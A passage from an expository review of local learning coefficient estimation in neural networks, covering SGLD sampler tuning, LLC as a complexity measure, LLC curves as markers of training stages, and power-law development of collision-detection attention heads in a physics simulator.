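The amount of computation is similar. The benchmark processes 25 million examples per estimate, and the eight chains process about 33 million. One long chain has more time to reach flat directions. Several shorter chains can run in parallel and reveal disagreements between their estimates, but each must repeat the burn-in. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that more chains would improve their estimates, but they preferred to test more networks. Discarding more steps reduces the bias from starting at the minimum but leaves fewer samples to average. Larger batches reduce noise, but each step takes more computation.

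The largest difference is in nβ. With β = 1/log n, nβ = 30 corresponds to a dataset of about 150 examples. For an LLC of 100, the average sampled loss would be about 3.3 above the starting loss at nβ = 30, and 0.0014 above it at nβ = 72,400. An estimate at high nβ therefore reflects a much smaller neighbourhood, closer to the limit that defines the LLC. In the w₁²w₂² example, where the true value is 0.5, lowering nβ from 72,400 to 30 reduces the estimate from 0.42 to 0.31.

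But a low nβ makes batch errors much less serious. With Carroll and colleagues' settings, the ratio of batch noise to intended noise falls from 1.6s to about 0.003s. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples, computing the starting loss from one batch shifts the estimate by about 0.09 instead of 320.

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, found a related trade-off in a small statistical model with a true learning coefficient of 0.75. They tested a method of Watanabe's that compares average losses at two inverse temperatures. Raising the ratio between the temperatures from 1.5 to 5 cut the variance from 0.053 to 0.0075, but raising it to 1,000 increased the bias from 0.023 to 0.058. The method also avoids the starting-loss error because it doesn't use the loss at w₀.

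Comparing values of γ alone is misleading, because the prior's influence depends on its strength relative to the loss, which is multiplied by nβ. γ is 100 times smaller for the regression transformers than for the benchmark, but γ/nβ is about 24 times larger, so their prior is stronger relative to the loss. The prior has little time to act in either case. Along a perfectly flat direction, it takes about 2/(εγ) steps to pull a weight back, which is 4 million for the regression transformers and 2 million for the benchmark at ε = 10⁻⁶. These SGLD chains stay near w₀ in such directions mostly because the runs are short, so lengthening a run or raising the step size can change the region that the estimate describes.

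### A procedure for tuning and checking

The first four steps follow published advice or practice:

1. Start with RMSPropSGLD, as Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend. For small networks, try SGHMC or SGNHT as well.
2. If possible, test the settings on a deep linear network with a known LLC, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* did.
3. Try a grid of step sizes and values of nβ on a few checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues plotted the estimate against the step size and looked for a plateau, a range in which the estimate stays roughly constant.
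4. Stay below step sizes that cause spikes in the loss trace, NaN values or estimates above d/2.

The remaining checks are inferences from how the estimator works, and the benchmark doesn't test them:

5. Average the starting loss over many batches. This takes little computation compared with the sampling.
6. Run at least four chains and report their spread and any failures. Don't average only the chains that survived.
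7. Double the length of the run. If the estimate keeps rising, the chain either hasn't settled or is drifting into a different region, and the loss trace may help to tell which.
8. Double the batch size. A clear fall in the estimate suggests that batch noise was inflating it.
9. With RMSPropSGLD, freeze the step sizes after burn-in and repeat the estimate. A clear fall would point to the missing correction term.

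## Reading the estimate as complexity or as a stage of training

An estimate that passes these checks still has to be interpreted. Researchers read the LLC of a single network as its complexity, and a change in the LLC during training as a sign that the network has entered a new stage.

### The LLC as a measure of complexity

In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) wanted a way to tell whether two networks that behave alike in tests will also behave alike elsewhere. They proposed comparing the networks' LLCs rather than their weights or losses, because very different weights can compute the same function and different functions can have the same loss. Networks with different LLCs differ in kind, but equal LLCs don't show whether they do.

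They preferred the LLC to the usual measures of flatness, which use only the Hessian. Losses of w⁴ and w⁶ have the same Hessian at zero, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/6. They also cared less about getting an unbiased estimate than about ranking networks correctly, with the simpler of two networks getting the lower estimate.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) later compared the LLC with a more practical idea of complexity, how far a network can be compressed before it stops working. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs needed more values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line fitted the relationship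 with an R² of about 0.98.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the number of values against the training step and got similar curves, so the close fit doesn't show that the LLC adds any information beyond how long a model has trained. Other kinds of compression gave less tidy results. When the team replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its LLC kept rising.

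The absolute values of the estimates are also a problem, because they are in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves call unrealistic for models of this size. According to their theory, the bits needed per weight should be about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated increase in loss. For an LLC of 500 in the largest model, this gives 0.00000007 bits, but even a weight with only two possible values takes one bit. The result therefore supports a link between higher estimates and lower compressibility, but not the formula.

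Grokking provides a better test because complexity can fall as training continues. A network that groks fits its training data early but learns to handle new data only much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new data climbed sharply and accuracy on the training data hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the network replaced a memorised solution with a simpler general one.

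### LLC curves as markers of stages

The idea of stages comes from Bayesian inference, where the posterior favours solutions with a low free energy, roughly n × loss + λ log n. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but an LLC 10 lower. The posterior favours the simpler solution up to about 9,100 examples and the one with lower loss after that. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, so applying this to training steps is an analogy.

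Carroll and colleagues used it to explain why some of their regression transformers first learn a general method, ridge regression, and later switch to memorising the training tasks. The LLC of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, and it overtook that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where this switch began to appear. They measured fully trained networks, so their result supports the explanation but doesn't show how the LLC changes during training when a network switches.

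Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC over training. They divided training into stages based on changes in its curve, and most stages coincided with changes in the network's internal structure and behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports similar results in a toy model that learns by trial and error. The estimate jumped whenever the model moved to a new kind of behaviour.

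In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to individual attention heads in a two-layer language model. They used the parameter-restricted LLC, which holds all weights outside the head fixed. A clustering algorithm given only the LLC curves sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. In the second layer, heads with low final LLCs tended to follow simple rules, such as matching brackets, while heads with high final LLCs had memorised a larger number of common word sequences.

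### Attention heads in a physics simulator

Hitchcock and colleagues examined whether the same thing happens in a network that learns physics. They trained a transformer-like model on 64 identical particles that fall and collide in a two-dimensional box. Particles that overlap push each other apart like damped springs. The model takes the positions and velocities of all the particles and predicts what they will be 0.005 time units later. The trained model works as a simulator when applied repeatedly to its own output, and over 1,000 steps the total energy stays close to that of the real system.

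The model has four blocks of eight attention heads, which pass information between particles. A head can leave some of its attention unassigned, so it doesn't have to attend to anything when no particles are touching. Five training runs of 64,000 steps each produced 160 heads to study.

They used two measures of what a head does. One, the collision detection score, is the average share of attention that a head gives to particles within a small, fixed distance. At the end of training, many heads scored about 0.95, and they call these true collision detection heads. Many others scored near zero. Partial heads, with scores between about 0.3 and 0.8, detected collisions only in some circumstances, such as when the particles had nearly settled. Collision detection heads formed in every block except the first.

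The attention-distance correlation is

c = average over all pairs i ≠ j of corr(dᵢⱼ, αᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two particles and αᵢⱼ is the attention that particle i gives to particle j. The size of this correlation can fall even as a head gets better at detecting collisions. A head that attends only to touching particles gives all the others zero attention, whether they are near or far, and a straight-line correlation captures this pattern poorly.

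For the parameter-restricted LLC, the authors used SGLD with a step size of 0.00075, γ = 1, nβ = 1,385 and batches of 256. They ran each chain for 10,000 steps and discarded the first 9,000. They used eight chains per checkpoint for their main example and four for the other heads, and smoothed the curves slightly. Early checkpoints needed a larger step size to settle in time, but the larger step size made later checkpoints diverge. Larger batches and longer runs helped, but no single group of settings worked for every head at every checkpoint.

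The estimates are very low. A head in this model has 8,192 weights apart from biases, so the LLC at a non-degenerate minimum would be half that, 4,096, but the plots run only from 0 to 12. Part of the gap may come from the prior. With these settings, a direction with loss cw² adds less than half of what it should to the estimate when c is below about 0.0004. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing checkpoints than for measuring how many weights a head effectively uses.

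### Power laws and plateaus

In most collision detection heads, the correlation eventually followed a power law, proportional to t^(−α), where t is the training step. The 44 listed fits have α between about 0.05 and 0.85. Of the six exceptions, three had a correlation that grew instead of falling, and three showed no clear power law. Four of the six were in the same block of the same training run. No head without collision detection behaviour followed a power law.

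The LLC levelled off during the periods when the correlation followed a power law. This result covers only 21 of the 44 heads, because the others didn't give acceptable loss traces with the shared settings. The missing heads may behave the same way, but the 21 aren't a random sample, because sampling problems could be more common at particular kinds of minima.

One head passed through two variants of collision detection:

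| | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Detects collisions near the floor | Detects nearly all collisions |
| Training steps in the fit | 4,352 to 12,032 | 14,976 to 64,000 |
| Fitted power law | t^(−0.32) | t^(−0.08) |
| Correlation, from the fit | 0.30 to 0.22 | 0.21 to 0.19 |
| LLC | Levels off briefly | Levels off at a higher value |

Heads with only one power law had no such intermediate plateau in the LLC. This makes the example more convincing, but the example is still only one head. The correlation also changes little within each period, so other curves might fit almost as well as a power law.

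### Why degeneracy can produce power laws

Hitchcock and colleagues explain the power laws by the shape of the loss near a degenerate minimum. In gradient flow, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, a weight moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope. For a loss of x², the slope is 2x, so the weight approaches zero exponentially, as e^(−2t). For a loss of x⁴, the slope is 4x³, which shrinks much faster near the minimum. The solution is

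x(t) = 1/√(8t + 1/x₀²)

where x₀ is the starting point. For large t, this falls as t^(−1/2). Going from 1 to 0.1 takes about 12 units of time, and going from 0.1 to 0.01 takes another 1,240. With a loss of x², each of these stages takes about 1.15.

The Łojasiewicz exponent θ extends this to many weights. It is the smallest number, at least 1/2 and below 1, for which

‖∇f‖ ≥ C |f − f*|^θ

holds near the minimum, where f is the loss, f* its minimum value and C a positive constant. For x², θ = 1/2, and convergence is exponential. For x⁴, θ = 3/4. Whenever θ is above 1/2, the distance to the minimum falls at least as fast as a power law with exponent (1 − θ)/(2θ − 1), which is 1/2 for x⁴. A sufficiently smooth measurement of the network, such as the correlation, then approaches its final value at least as fast as some power law.

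Degeneracy alone doesn't produce power-law convergence. A loss of x² in a model with a second, unused weight has a singular Hessian but still converges exponentially. Power laws require a more complicated minimum, such as that of x⁴ or a point where several valleys cross. The theorem also assumes smooth gradient flow, whereas the authors trained with Adam, which rescales noisy gradients. They present a version for real training as a hypothesis.

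The fitted exponents need care too, because the theory describes how far a measurement is from its final value, but the fits use the correlation itself, as if its final value were zero. If the second variant's correlation eventually settled at 0.15, the endpoints in the table would give an exponent of about 0.34 instead of 0.08.

Slower convergence goes with a lower LLC in the simplest examples, but not always. For a loss of x^k with k above 2, the weight falls as t^(−1/(k−2)) and the LLC is 1/k, so a higher k means slower convergence and a lower LLC. But in the head with two variants, the power law became slower while the LLC rose. This can happen because the slowest directions determine the speed, whereas every direction can contribute to the LLC. The authors acknowledge that the relationship is complex and not fully understood.

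### Early training and fine-tuning

If structures inside a network develop by power laws, they take a long time to finish. A quantity that falls as t^(−0.32) halves each time the total number of steps grows by a factor of about 8.7. With an exponent of 0.08, the factor is about 5,800. Under exponential convergence, by contrast, each halving takes the same number of extra steps.

The authors infer that structures formed early will end up much better developed than those formed late. If so, it would be especially important to encourage good structures and prevent bad ones early in training. They call this only a partial explanation of why early training matters, because they didn't study how one structure affects the formation of others.

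They also suggest that fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, is unlikely to change the model's existing structures much. They caution, however, that fine-tuning changes the loss landscape. This is a serious limitation, because a structure near a minimum of the old loss may be on a steep slope of the new one and could change quickly.

### The LLC as a detector

The study also gives a reason not to use the LLC to detect new structures. The power law in the correlation became clear well before the LLC levelled off, and the change from one power law to the other showed more precisely than the LLC curve when the transition happened. The study suggests that tracking how a component changes may reveal a new structure earlier than measuring degeneracy would.

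The correlation also takes far less computation than estimating the LLC. A single LLC estimate with eight chains processes about 20 million examples, five times as many as the entire training run.

But the correlation is specific to this model and task, and someone would only think to measure it if they already suspected that heads will respond to the distance between particles. Estimating the LLC doesn't require such a guess, so it could still be useful when nobody knows what structure to look for.

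In their 2026 paper, Hitchcock and colleagues tried something in between. They trained a similar particle model and estimated its susceptibility, which measures how the loss around a checkpoint responds to a change in the data. In this case, the change was to count states with strong collision forces more heavily. When they sampled only the attention heads' weights, the susceptibility changed from positive to negative just as the model's errors on colliding particles fell rapidly. It stayed flat when they sampled all the weights. This approach still requires choosing which property of the data to vary, and they didn't systematically test how much the result depends on the sampler's settings.

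In all of these studies, the researchers matched curves to changes they could also observe in other ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the evidence for LLC-based stages as largely retrospective and notes that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

### From a change in the curve to a new stage

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that checkpoints taken during training are unlikely to be the minima that Watanabe's theorem requires. This can affect the shape of the whole curve. If the loss at a checkpoint is higher than at a nearby minimum and the chain moves to that minimum, the estimate is too low by nβ times the difference in loss. With the physics study's nβ of 1,385, a difference of 0.002 lowers the estimate by about 2.8, a large error on a scale from 0 to 12.

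This error shrinks as training brings the weights closer to the minimum, so the estimate can rise and level off even if the LLC at the minimum stays the same. This effect could partly explain the curves in the physics study. One could check by taking a checkpoint, training only the head in question further, seeing how far the loss falls, and then estimating the LLC again.

Sampling error can also change during training. Hitchcock and colleagues found that chains settled more slowly at early checkpoints, so a run that is slightly too short would underestimate the early values most and make the curve rise. Urdshals and colleagues use the same settings at every checkpoint because they hypothesize that temperature doesn't distort comparisons over time, but they don't test this.

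In their benchmark on deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the estimates had different biases at special and generic parameters. This suggests, though they do not draw this conclusion themselves, that the bias may also change when a network moves between regions with different kinds of degeneracy. For example, if the true LLC is 100 at two checkpoints, but the estimate is accurate at one and 10% too high at the other, the estimated curve would show a step from 100 to 110.

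Good order preservation in the benchmark doesn't rule this out, because Hitchcock and Hoogland measured it only between different networks at special parameters. Wang and colleagues say they have reason to believe their estimates put heads in the right order, but they can't check this against true values.

The best reply is that many uses need only relative changes. Locating a transition requires the curve to change at the right time, which a constant or slowly varying bias wouldn't prevent. Wang and colleagues also found that the curves sorted attention heads by function, and it would be surprising if sampling errors alone did that. But a sudden change in bias can look the same as a sudden change in the LLC, so a step in the curve is much better evidence of a new stage when the network's behaviour changes at the same time.
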